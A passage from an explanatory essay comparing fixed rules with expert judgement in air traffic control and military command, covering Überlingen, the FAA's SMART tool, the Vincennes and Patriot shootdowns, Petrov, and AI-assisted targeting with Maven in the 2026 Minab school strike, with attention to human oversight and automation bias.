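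The collision is a strong counterexample to the view that people should be free to depart from a programmed command. If the Tupolev's crew had climbed, the aircraft would almost certainly have missed each other. The controller's instruction wasn't foolish in itself and might well have worked if the 757 had stayed level.

| | 757 descends, as TCAS commands | 757 stays level |
|---|---|---|
| **Tupolev climbs, as TCAS commands** | The aircraft separate | The aircraft separate |
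| **Tupolev descends, as the controller instructs** | The aircraft collide | The aircraft probably separate |

Better judgement in one cockpit can't reliably solve this problem, because the right choice depends on what the other crew does, and the crews had no time to discuss it. A fixed rule works here because it lets each crew predict what the other will do. Pilots also have too few real encounters like this to develop an intuition for them.

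The Tupolev's crew obeyed the controller instead of TCAS because they were following a different rule, not intuition. Their manual treated the controller's instructions as one of the most important protections against a collision and TCAS as an additional aid. The investigators found that the international rules and the manuals were incomplete and partly contradictory, so the crew had to resolve a conflict between rules within seconds.

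The rule-makers could also have foreseen this conflict. In January 2001, two Japan Airlines aircraft narrowly missed each other after one crew followed a controller's instruction to descend instead of a TCAS command to climb. The pilots swerved, injuring about 100 people. After Überlingen, the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency, made it explicit that pilots should follow TCAS even if a controller tells them otherwise. Pilots can still refuse if obeying would endanger the aircraft, for example by causing a stall.

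TCAS was designed to reverse its commands when one crew disobeyed, but this didn't work reliably when both aircraft were descending at nearly the same height. Engineers corrected the problem in a later version. The remedies for Überlingen therefore included a clearer rule for pilots and better software, but neither would have made up for the lack of a second controller or a working telephone.

### SMART

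The FAA's latest system, Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories (SMART), is much less ambitious than AERA 3. It uses AI to predict where traffic or bad weather will cause congestion. Air Space Intelligence supplies it under a 12-year, $875 million contract. The FAA began using it on 21 September 2026 for flights at the three main airports around Washington, D.C. *FAA Launches AI-Supported Air Traffic Tool* (Ryan, 2026) reports that it lets staff consider changes to routes and schedules hours or days ahead.

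Pope (2026), in *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool*, describes how a recommendation reaches the people who can act on it:

1. SMART combines about 200 streams of data, including weather, flight paths and how many controllers are on duty.
2. FAA specialists in Washington review the results and send recommendations to the agency's national command centre in Virginia.
3. The command centre passes them to the facilities that control the affected airspace.
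4. Local managers decide whether to act on them.

Airlines can also turn down a new route. *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, a short public summary from the FAA, calls the system a "planning layer" and says that controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart. SMART therefore stays within the limit that the National Research Council recommended in 1998. It also leaves controllers the decisions that give them most of their practice.

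On 10 November the FAA announced it was extending SMART to all 22 of its en-route centres. By then the system had helped reroute 180 flights, or fewer than four a day. The average rerouted flight was 10 minutes shorter and burned almost 80 gallons less fuel. Hurt (2026), in *Atlanta one of first to see new AI air traffic control tool*, later put the total at more than 200 flights. Delta Air Lines said FAA facilities around Atlanta accepted 50 of 58 recommendations.

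An acceptance rate of 86 per cent could mean that the advice was good or that managers rarely questioned it. To tell the difference, the FAA would need to know which of the 58 recommendations were poor and whether managers refused those. The savings don't show which is true, because they measure efficiency, not safety. Even if none of the first 200 reroutes had caused a problem, the true rate of problems could be as high as about 1.5 per cent.

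### Objections to the rollout

More than two dozen members of Congress asked the FAA on 9 October to pause SMART. In their letter, published by the Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (2026), they wrote that they had seen no safety evaluation and knew of no effort to train staff. They had also heard that some frontline workers learned about SMART only days before it started, or not at all. They worried about giving a new tool to controllers who were already short-staffed.

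Officials replied mainly that people would stay in charge. The Jerusalem Post's *FAA asked to pause use of Washington-area flight management AI tool* quotes FAA head Bryan Bedford, who expected "much better decisions" from better tools. *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool* (Graham, 2026) reports that Representative Don Beyer said a private conversation with Bedford had relieved some of his worries. A week later, however, Beyer was among those who asked for a pause.

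The lawmakers had also asked about a planned 90-day evaluation and the standards that SMART would have to meet before going nationwide. If the 90 days began at the launch, they would end on 20 December, but the FAA announced the expansion on day 50. Ryan (2026) noted in *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* that the announcement did not answer the questions about testing and training. Ryan (2026) reported in *Lawmakers Question FAA’s Nationwide AI Rollout* that House Democrats were still asking for details on 24 November.

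The controllers' union says the FAA did not consult it on the design, testing or introduction of SMART, according to BigGo Finance's *FAA Takes $875 Million AI Route Tool to All 22 Centers* (2026). The union's president, Nick Daniels, has nevertheless described the system as a tool for planning ahead, not for separating aircraft. Consulting controllers could be useful because they may know of local problems that don't appear in any of the 200 data streams, and it could also help staff trust the system for good reasons. Flight dispatchers at Alaska Airlines, which already used the company's software, took some convincing that it was only an aid, according to OPB's *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* (2026).

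SMART could still affect controllers' skills indirectly. If it prevents congestion well, controllers will spend less time handling very busy sectors. That makes ordinary days safer, but controllers may be less prepared when a storm develops unexpectedly or the system fails and traffic arrives all at once. The FAA could check for this by giving controllers the same difficult simulator exercises before SMART arrives and again a year or two later. So far it has announced results only for flights, minutes and fuel.

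### AI controllers in the UK

Project Bluebird goes further than SMART because its AI agents practise the controller's own job. The project began in 2021 as a partnership between the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Exeter and NATS, the UK's main air traffic control company. The researchers are building a digital twin, a detailed computer model of real airspace and traffic, in which AI agents direct simulated aircraft. They aim eventually to test the agents in live trials.

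If such an agent gave instructions to real aircraft without a person's approval, it would exceed the limit that the National Research Council's panel recommended in 1998. The panel could not have known how capable learned systems would become, so its advice may deserve another look. But an agent that does well in the digital twin may still fail in a situation that the twin's builders did not anticipate.

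Researchers can reduce this risk by letting an agent watch live traffic and recording what it would have done, while a person stays in control. Some disagreements between the two would reveal the agent's mistakes, and others might reveal a better solution than the controller's. Controllers could also train on these cases, as professional Go players train with Go programs.

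## Military command

Air traffic controllers have to deal with storms, faulty equipment and pilots who mishear them, but military commanders face an enemy who wants them to fail and looks for situations that their rules don't cover. Armies still write down much of how their people should make decisions, because units that can't predict one another are dangerous to each other. For example, gunners and friendly helicopter pilots need to know each other's plans so that no helicopter crosses the path of the shells.

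Written rules also help keep the use of force lawful. Rules of engagement set out when soldiers may fire, so a nineteen-year-old at a checkpoint doesn't have to work out the law of war while a car approaches. Written rules help armies replace people quickly, too. Officers change posts every few years in peacetime and may die without warning in wartime, so a newcomer has to be able to join a headquarters mid-battle and understand what the staff are doing.

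### An enemy who learns the rules

An enemy can exploit a sensible rule. For example, a rule that warships should treat any aircraft in a civilian air corridor as harmless would protect airliners only until an enemy found out about it. After an American warship shot down an airliner in 1988, Admiral William Crowe, then the highest-ranking US officer, pointed out in his comments on the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) that an attacker would probably prefer to fly in a corridor if that confused its target.

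In the earlier invented example, rules succeeded more often than experts as long as fewer than about 7.4 per cent of crises were unforeseen. Unlike storms, attacks can become more common because the rules don't cover them. Suppose that 2 per cent of attacks fall outside the rules. If the enemy discovers the gap and shifts a tenth of its other attacks to exploit it, the share rises to 11.8 per cent, and experts do better than rules.

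An enemy can exploit intuition too, by showing experienced commanders a pattern they expect to see. In 1944 the Allies created a fictitious army in south-east England, and German commanders, who already expected an invasion near Calais, kept forces there after the Normandy landings.

Commanders also get much less feedback than controllers. A general may fight one war in a career and never find out whether another plan would have gone better. By the standards of Kahneman and Klein, a sergeant who has practised dozens of ambushes may have trustworthy intuitions about the next one, but we have little reason to trust a general's intuition about a whole campaign. Exercises against a skilled opposing force provide some of the missing practice.

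### Planning by comparison and by recognition

The US Army's formal method of planning, the military decision-making process, has seven steps:

1. The headquarters receives a mission.
2. The staff analyse it, including what the enemy could do and what resources they have.
3. They develop several courses of action.
4. They war-game each one by working through the enemy's likely responses.
5. They compare the results against a set of criteria.
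6. The commander chooses a course of action.
7. The staff turn it into orders.

This procedure sets out how to make a plan, but doesn't dictate which plan to choose. It makes inexperienced staff consider fuel, roads and enemy reserves, which they might otherwise forget. But it is slow, and a staff that develops three plans in equal detail does a lot of work on two that it may never use.

Klein and several military researchers later proposed a faster method based on recognition-primed decision, his account of how fire commanders choose. The commander draws on experience to pick a promising course of action early, and the staff war-game it and fix its weaknesses. They look for another only if the first fails. The method keeps the war game, which tests the commander's intuition, but drops most of the comparison between options. It depends heavily on the commander's first idea being reasonable.

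Rolf Roth, a Norwegian naval officer, thought that armies had neglected intuition. In *The Rational Analytical Approach to Decision-Making* (2004), he wrote that British doctrine praised intuition and creativity, but that training and exercises concentrated almost entirely on analysis. Officers were expected to develop their intuition once a war began. Roth wanted intuition to supplement formal planning. He also described how a commander's fixed ideas can lead to disaster, citing those that made Stalin disregard his allies' warnings of a German attack in 1941.

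The US Army's trials of digital command systems in the 1990s offer some evidence that experience matters. Dymek (1998), in *Developing Situational Understanding*, reported that commanders and staff officers in a battalion-sized trial either distrusted the new information or waited for more of it, which could have let the enemy act first. In a later trial with a division, decision-making improved among colonels and generals, which Dymek attributed to their experience of deciding with much poorer information. The trials didn't separate the effect of experience from that of rank or staff size, so this explanation is plausible but unproven. Dymek's example of what the screens left out is more persuasive. A detailed map shows a snowy trail, but an officer has to know that the fourth sixty-ton vehicle to use it will be driving on ice.

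### Mission command

Armies combine rules with judgement through an approach that NATO forces call mission command, which German armies developed in the nineteenth century. A superior tells subordinates what to achieve and why, and leaves them to decide how. For example, a captain might be ordered to keep the enemy off a bridge until dusk so that the rest of the brigade can cross. If the enemy starts crossing the river somewhere else, a captain who knows the purpose can leave the bridge to stop them, whereas one told only to occupy the bridge might stay there while the brigade is cut off.

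Mission command addresses the Dreyfus brothers' worry better than most systems in dangerous work. Subordinates choose their own plans and have to live with the results, which is how the brothers thought people progress beyond competence. It works only if subordinates already have some skill and their superiors trust them. It also suits some tasks better than others. The captain can improvise at the bridge but must keep to the boundaries that mark where friendly artillery may fire, because the people nearby, as at Überlingen, are relying on everyone to follow the same rule.

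### The *Vincennes*, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis radar and weapons system recorded what its sensors detected and which buttons the crew pressed, so investigators could compare these records with what the crew said they had seen.

The *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters there, and intelligence reports had warned of a possible attack over the Fourth of July weekend.

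| Time | What the aircraft was doing | What the crew did |
|---|---|---|
| 6:47 | Took off and began a normal climb | Detected it 47 nautical miles away |
| 6:50 | Sent a civilian identification code | Picked up a military code for a moment and reported an F-14 |
| 6:51 | Came within 28 miles | Told headquarters they would fire at 20 miles unless it turned away |
| 6:52 | Climbed through 10,000 feet | Kept sending warnings; the captain held fire at 20 miles |
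| 6:53 | Kept climbing | Began to report that it was descending |
| 6:54 | Reached 13,500 feet | Fired two missiles, which hit it 8 miles away |

The military code may have come from another aircraft at Bandar Abbas. An operator had pointed the code reader at the airport, and the reader didn't automatically follow the airliner as it flew away.

The rules of engagement allowed the captain, Will Rogers, to fire first if an aircraft showed hostile intent, and stressed his duty to protect the ship. US commanders had revised them after an Iraqi missile attack on the frigate *Stark* the year before. Crews also had local instructions to label every aircraft coming from Iran "unknown assumed enemy". After the shootdown, General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, ordered his staff to correct those instructions. Rogers still had to judge for himself whether this aircraft was hostile,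 because no rule determined that. He had about four minutes' warning and less than a minute for the final decision.

The captain's judgement relied on other people's. A petty officer repeatedly told the team that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, although the petty officer's own display would have shown it climbing. Medical experts suggested that somebody convinced of an attack may misread evidence to fit that belief. The captain's main adviser on air defence passed the report on without checking it, although a glance at the nearest console would have corrected the mistake. The adviser, who had served on the ship for five years and had the captain's full confidence, told investigators that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people".

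Crist thought the false report of a descent might have been pivotal. Crowe thought it probably hadn't decided the outcome, because the aircraft was approaching, had left a military airfield and hadn't answered any warnings. Both concluded that Rogers had acted reasonably on what he knew. They were judging their own forces, and the investigators had no access to the airliner's flight recorder. Even so, the tapes make it hard to dispute that the ship's crew misjudged the altitude despite correct sensor readings.

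The shootdown counts against the idea that intuition will save people from rigid systems. Like Klein's fire commanders, the crew saw what looked like a familiar threat and knew how to respond, but they had misidentified it. The consoles showed evidence that should have made them reconsider, but the people who needed to see it were looking elsewhere or listening to colleagues.

Klein himself blamed the equipment, according to Roth, because its design made important information hard for the crew to pick out. The ship's large screens couldn't show altitude, so people had to read it as a number on a smaller display and remember whether it had gone up or down. Ding (2024) also traces the accident partly to decisions that procurement officials and contractors made while developing the software. These explanations don't fully clear the crew, since the correct number was in front of the adviser,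 but they suggest an easier remedy than making every officer an expert. Crowe recommended a better display and asked for a senior officer to confirm any important report that arrives just before the captain fires, a simple rule that would have taken seconds to follow.

The first public account of the shootdown repeated the crew's mistakes. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reports that Crowe originally said the aircraft was diving outside its air corridor. Investigators found that it was climbing inside the corridor.

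### Displays for people under stress

The US Navy responded with a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) cites an analysis of how ships' commanders and their deputies made decisions. In 87 per cent of the exchanges about what was happening, officers compared events with ones they had seen before, and in 12 per cent they built a story to explain the events. They chose 94 per cent of their actions by recognising which tactic applied under the rules of engagement.

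Like the fire commanders, these officers needed experience to know which rule applied. Misidentifying an aircraft is therefore dangerous, because once an officer is sure that an airliner is a fighter, the rules lead quickly to the wrong action.

In early tests, experienced teams forgot whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, confused track 7003 with track 7033, and held on to their first assessment despite new information. The researchers built a decision aid to make these mistakes less likely. It drew each aircraft's recent path, so nobody had to remember its earlier altitude. A panel listed the evidence that the aircraft was a threat, the evidence that it wasn't, and what an officer would have to assume to believe either. Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison's *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress* explains that the designers mostly avoided displays that tell people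 what to do without saying why. Officers had said they wanted to see the raw data before deciding to fire.

One panel did suggest actions, showing when the ship's orders called for each step, such as sending a warning, and which steps the crew had already taken. This was useful because most errors in early tests were omissions, such as failing to take defensive measures in time.

Morrison and colleagues tested the aid with eight expert teams in a simulator. Each team handled two crowded, ambiguous scenarios with the aid and two without it.

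| Measure | Effect of the aid |
|---|---|
| Identifying the most important aircraft and ships early or midway through | Significantly better |
| Identifying them late in the scenario | No clear difference |
| Taking defensive action in time against imminent threats | Significantly more often |
| Warning other aircraft or aiming radar at them | No difference |
| Talking to exchange basic sensor data | Significantly less |
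| Share of talk about the most important contacts | No significant difference |

The teams looked at the aid in about 66 per cent of the researchers' spot checks and rated its usefulness 5.97 out of 7. The early improvement could matter a great deal because a crew that picks out a contact sooner has more time to find out what it is.

But the researchers didn't report how often teams fired at harmless aircraft, the mistake that prompted the programme. More frequent defensive action is an improvement only if the threats are real. The test also involved only eight teams, and its designers were testing their own product. It supports the modest conclusion that experts notice more when a display shows information they would otherwise have to remember, and that a decision aid can help people think without making the decision for them.

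### Stanislav Petrov, 1983

*Army of None*, Paul Scharre's book about autonomous weapons, describes a Soviet officer who had to decide whether to trust an automated warning. Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Oko satellite system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile. Soviet forces were already on alert and feared retaliation for shooting down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier, which had killed 269 people.

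The system soon reported four more missiles. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, was supposed to pass the warning up the chain of command. Instead he told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He was right. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the satellite warning.

Petrov later described a gut feeling, but he also gave reasons. He thought that a real American attack would involve hundreds of missiles, not five, and he knew that Oko was new and unreliable. Ground radar didn't confirm any missiles. His judgement doesn't quite fit the Dreyfus brothers' account of intuition, which relies on recognising familiar situations, since nobody had seen a nuclear attack like this before. Petrov was an engineer who knew the system well, and he seems to have combined suspicion of the machine with reasoning about how the Americans would behave.

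Some invented figures show why the argument was a good one. Suppose the chance of a real attack that night was 1 in 10,000, that Oko would detect 99 per cent of real attacks, and that it gave a false alarm on one night in 1,000. The chance that an alarm was real would be

(0.0001 × 0.99) / (0.0001 × 0.99 + 0.9999 × 0.001),

or about 9 per cent. Now suppose that only 1 per cent of real attacks would start with so few missiles, while half of false alarms would look like this. The chance falls to about 0.2 per cent. But if Petrov had believed before the alarm that the chance of an attack was 1 in 100, he would have reached 91 per cent after the alarm and still 17 per cent after counting the missiles. The same reasoning gives a much less comfortable answer to somebody who already expects a war.

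Petrov's rule required him to report a warning, not to launch anything. His superiors would have had to decide what to do, and nobody knows whether they would have believed the warning. People who say he saved the world are assuming that his superiors would have believed it.

A single case can disprove a claim about what always happens. Petrov's case shows that people who work under strict military rules don't always obey the machine, and the *Vincennes* case shows that an experienced crew can fail to notice when the data contradict them. A well-recorded case can also show how a failure developed, as the Aegis tapes did. But one case can't show how often officers would make the same choice. Petrov may have been unusual, even the one Soviet officer in twenty who would have doubted the alarm. His success also doesn't show that officers should generally be free to dismiss warnings, because an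 officer could make the same kind of decision about a real one.

### The Patriot shootdowns, 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three airmen. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist for the US Army, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s and later led the Army's study of what went wrong. His *Patriot Wars* (2017) describes both incidents.

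| | Tornado | F-18 |
|---|---|---|
| What the system reported | A missile that homes in on radar | A ballistic missile, which was really radar interference |
| What the rules said | Crews could fire in self-defence | Launchers stayed on standby until ordered to "ready" |
| What people did | Accepted the report and let the system engage | Ordered the launchers to "ready", only meaning to prepare |
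| What happened | The battery shot down the aircraft | The system fired automatically, and the missile found the F-18 |

After the Tornado's loss, commanders had put the launchers on standby to give themselves a second look before firing, but left the batteries in automatic mode. The officer who gave the order to get ready either didn't know this or forgot it under pressure. Only someone who understood how the modes worked together would have seen the gap in this precaution.

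Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Almost anything Safeguard detected there during a nuclear war would have been hostile, so it made sense to let a computer fight the battle. Patriot works in skies crowded with friendly aircraft, and in Hawley's view its rules were too brittle for the ambiguous situations that arise there. The Army nevertheless came to trust the automatic mode after using it against Iraqi missiles in 1991, and then reduced the crews' experience and training.

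*The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) describes how the crews' job also changed. Operators who once controlled each engagement became supervisors of an automatic process, so they had less to do but needed to understand more. Yet the Army's own board of inquiry criticised their training for "rote drills" instead of critical thinking, and crews qualified by carrying out the drills correctly. Hawley thought this made the crews brittle in the same way as the software. He wrote that a poorly trained crew turns an automated weapon into "a de facto fully automated system".

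The Patriot case fits the argument against rules better than the others in this section, because the crews erred by doing what they had learned to do. In the Dreyfus model, such drills would not have brought them even to competence. Hawley's explanation is also more credible because he wrote a first version of the 2005 paper in 1992. One of the Army's investigators told him that it had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in 2003.

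There are still reasons for caution. No better-trained crews faced the same false reports, so nobody knows how many would have held fire. Commanders had also told crews to trust the system without question, which encouraged automation bias and could have overridden an expert's doubts. Ding points instead to a gap between the Army's users and the contractors who wrote the software. Hawley had long argued for more caution and training, so he had a position to defend.

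Hawley's remedy includes a lot of automation. A crew that has to stop many ballistic missiles at once can't approve each shot in time, and people who distrust the system too much could let one through. Hawley wanted crews to practise difficult cases until they learned when to trust the machine. He wrote in 2017 that the Army now taught crews to question the system's identifications, but that training was still too short and soldiers left the job before they became highly skilled. In tests, crews still made similar mistakes when events didn't follow the script.

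After the F-18's loss, the Air Force stopped Patriot crews from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. The crews shot down no more friendly aircraft, but Hawley points out that they often had too little time to get permission before a ballistic missile arrived. Luckily, no more missiles came.

### Machines that write battle plans

Newer military systems identify what is on the radar and also suggest what to do next. In 2025 the US Air Force held a series of experiments called DASH, which compared plans written by officers with plans from AI tools. According to Major General Robert Claude, one tool produced ten courses of action in about ten seconds, while people took about sixteen minutes to produce three. But not all of the tool's plans would have worked.

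The Air Force reported much better results from its third experiment later that year. The tools were up to 90 per cent faster than people, who took about 19 minutes. Of the best tool's plans, 97 per cent were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48 per cent of people's plans. This comparison slightly favours the tools because it sets the best one against people in general. Even so, the gap is large and hard to reconcile with the Dreyfus brothers' belief that programs could be "at best competent".

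Speed helps less if somebody has to check the plans. If an officer needs two minutes to check each one, ten plans that the machine writes in ten seconds take 20 minutes to check, which is longer than people took to write three. An officer in a hurry will probably check only one or two, or none. The 3 per cent of bad plans may also be hard to spot, especially for officers who no longer write their own. And an enemy who learns how the tool plans may try to create situations in which it plans badly, which a scripted experiment can't easily test.

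In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn studied who is most likely to accept a machine's advice. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, sometimes with advice from an AI system or a human analyst. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among people who knew a lot.

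If officers behave similarly, a short introduction to an AI tool could make them more likely to follow its mistakes. Hawley's demand for long practice with difficult cases looks more sensible than a morning's briefing. But the participants were members of the public with nothing at stake, and the researchers compared people who already differed in how much they knew, rather than training people and measuring the change.

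### Maven and the school in Minab

The United States has used AI on a large scale to choose targets in its war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that American forces relied on Palantir's Maven Smart System to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons. Maven combines data from many sources and lets staff plan a strike in one program, which can cut hours or days of work to minutes. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, Maven included Anthropic's Claude model, which suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day.

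That day, a strike hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. At least 123 children died, and estimates of total deaths range from about 150 to 175. The Washington Post (2026) reported in March that a preliminary inquiry appeared to show that US forces were responsible, probably because of an intelligence error about the target. The building had once been part of a naval base, but satellite images showed that a wall had separated it from the base since 2015.

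The Decoder, citing the *Los Angeles Times*, reports that an analyst flagged the change in 2019 in a digital tool not connected to the official target database. Staff reviewed the site several times afterwards, but nobody updated the database.

Press accounts disagree about how much Maven mattered. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who blamed people and outdated data. Human reviewers with the old information would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military unless they compared old and new images, and it was unclear whether anyone had asked for that. In September, Bloomberg reported that Pentagon investigators had concluded that bad intelligence, old images and excessive use of Maven all contributed, according to *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine*, a French summary of its report.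 *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter article on the same investigation, adds that officials involved in the unreleased review also blamed staff cuts, although its headline names only AI.

Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's September article "Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a person makes the final decision and that he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

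The Pentagon hasn't released its findings, which could settle some of this. It opened a formal investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. The Associated Press (2026) found in early July that the administration had still not directly accepted blame, although the military had evidence almost immediately that the school had been hit. Later that month, Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that members of Congress had demanded the results. *Newsweek* reported that the findings were still unpublished on 26 November.

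The possible causes have different remedies. If the database was wrong and nobody had time or reason to question it, a careful staff working by hand might have made the same mistake, and the remedy is to connect the analyst's tool to the database. If reviewers skipped checks because Maven had recommended the target, the strike is a case of automation bias. Both explanations could be true, and it would help to know how long people spent on this target, which images they saw and whether Maven recommended it at all.

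Faster targeting could lead to more wrong strikes even if Maven itself made no mistakes. If 99.5 per cent of entries in a target database are correct, a force that strikes ten targets will probably hit no wrong ones, but one that strikes 1,000 should expect to hit about five. If comparing old and new images took an hour per target, checking all 1,000 would take about 42 people a full day of non-stop work. An organisation that uses AI to choose targets faster also needs to check them faster, or start checking well before the war.

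Minab can't show whether AI makes such mistakes more common, because US forces also made them without this system. Crootof (2026) compares it with a 2015 strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan, which killed at least 42 people, and a 2021 strike that killed ten civilians. Broader evidence is limited. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, found that civilian harm increased when the United States introduced early AI targeting in Somalia, and found no evidence that AI had reduced it. But the increase could also have come from a change in where or how often forces attacked. Air Force Times cites 2024 Pentagon figures showing that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Maven's rate fell below 30 per cent in conditions such as poor weather. AI has improved a great deal since then, and recognising an object wouldn't have revealed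 that a former naval building was now a school.

Palantir has begun to emphasise civilian protection when selling its products, according to TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026). Other countries are going ahead without the Pentagon's findings. On 27 November, Poland signed a contract worth about $300 million to use Maven for five years, and the software will suggest possible actions to Polish commanders (Weeks, *Poland Purchases Palantir’s Maven Software*, 2026).
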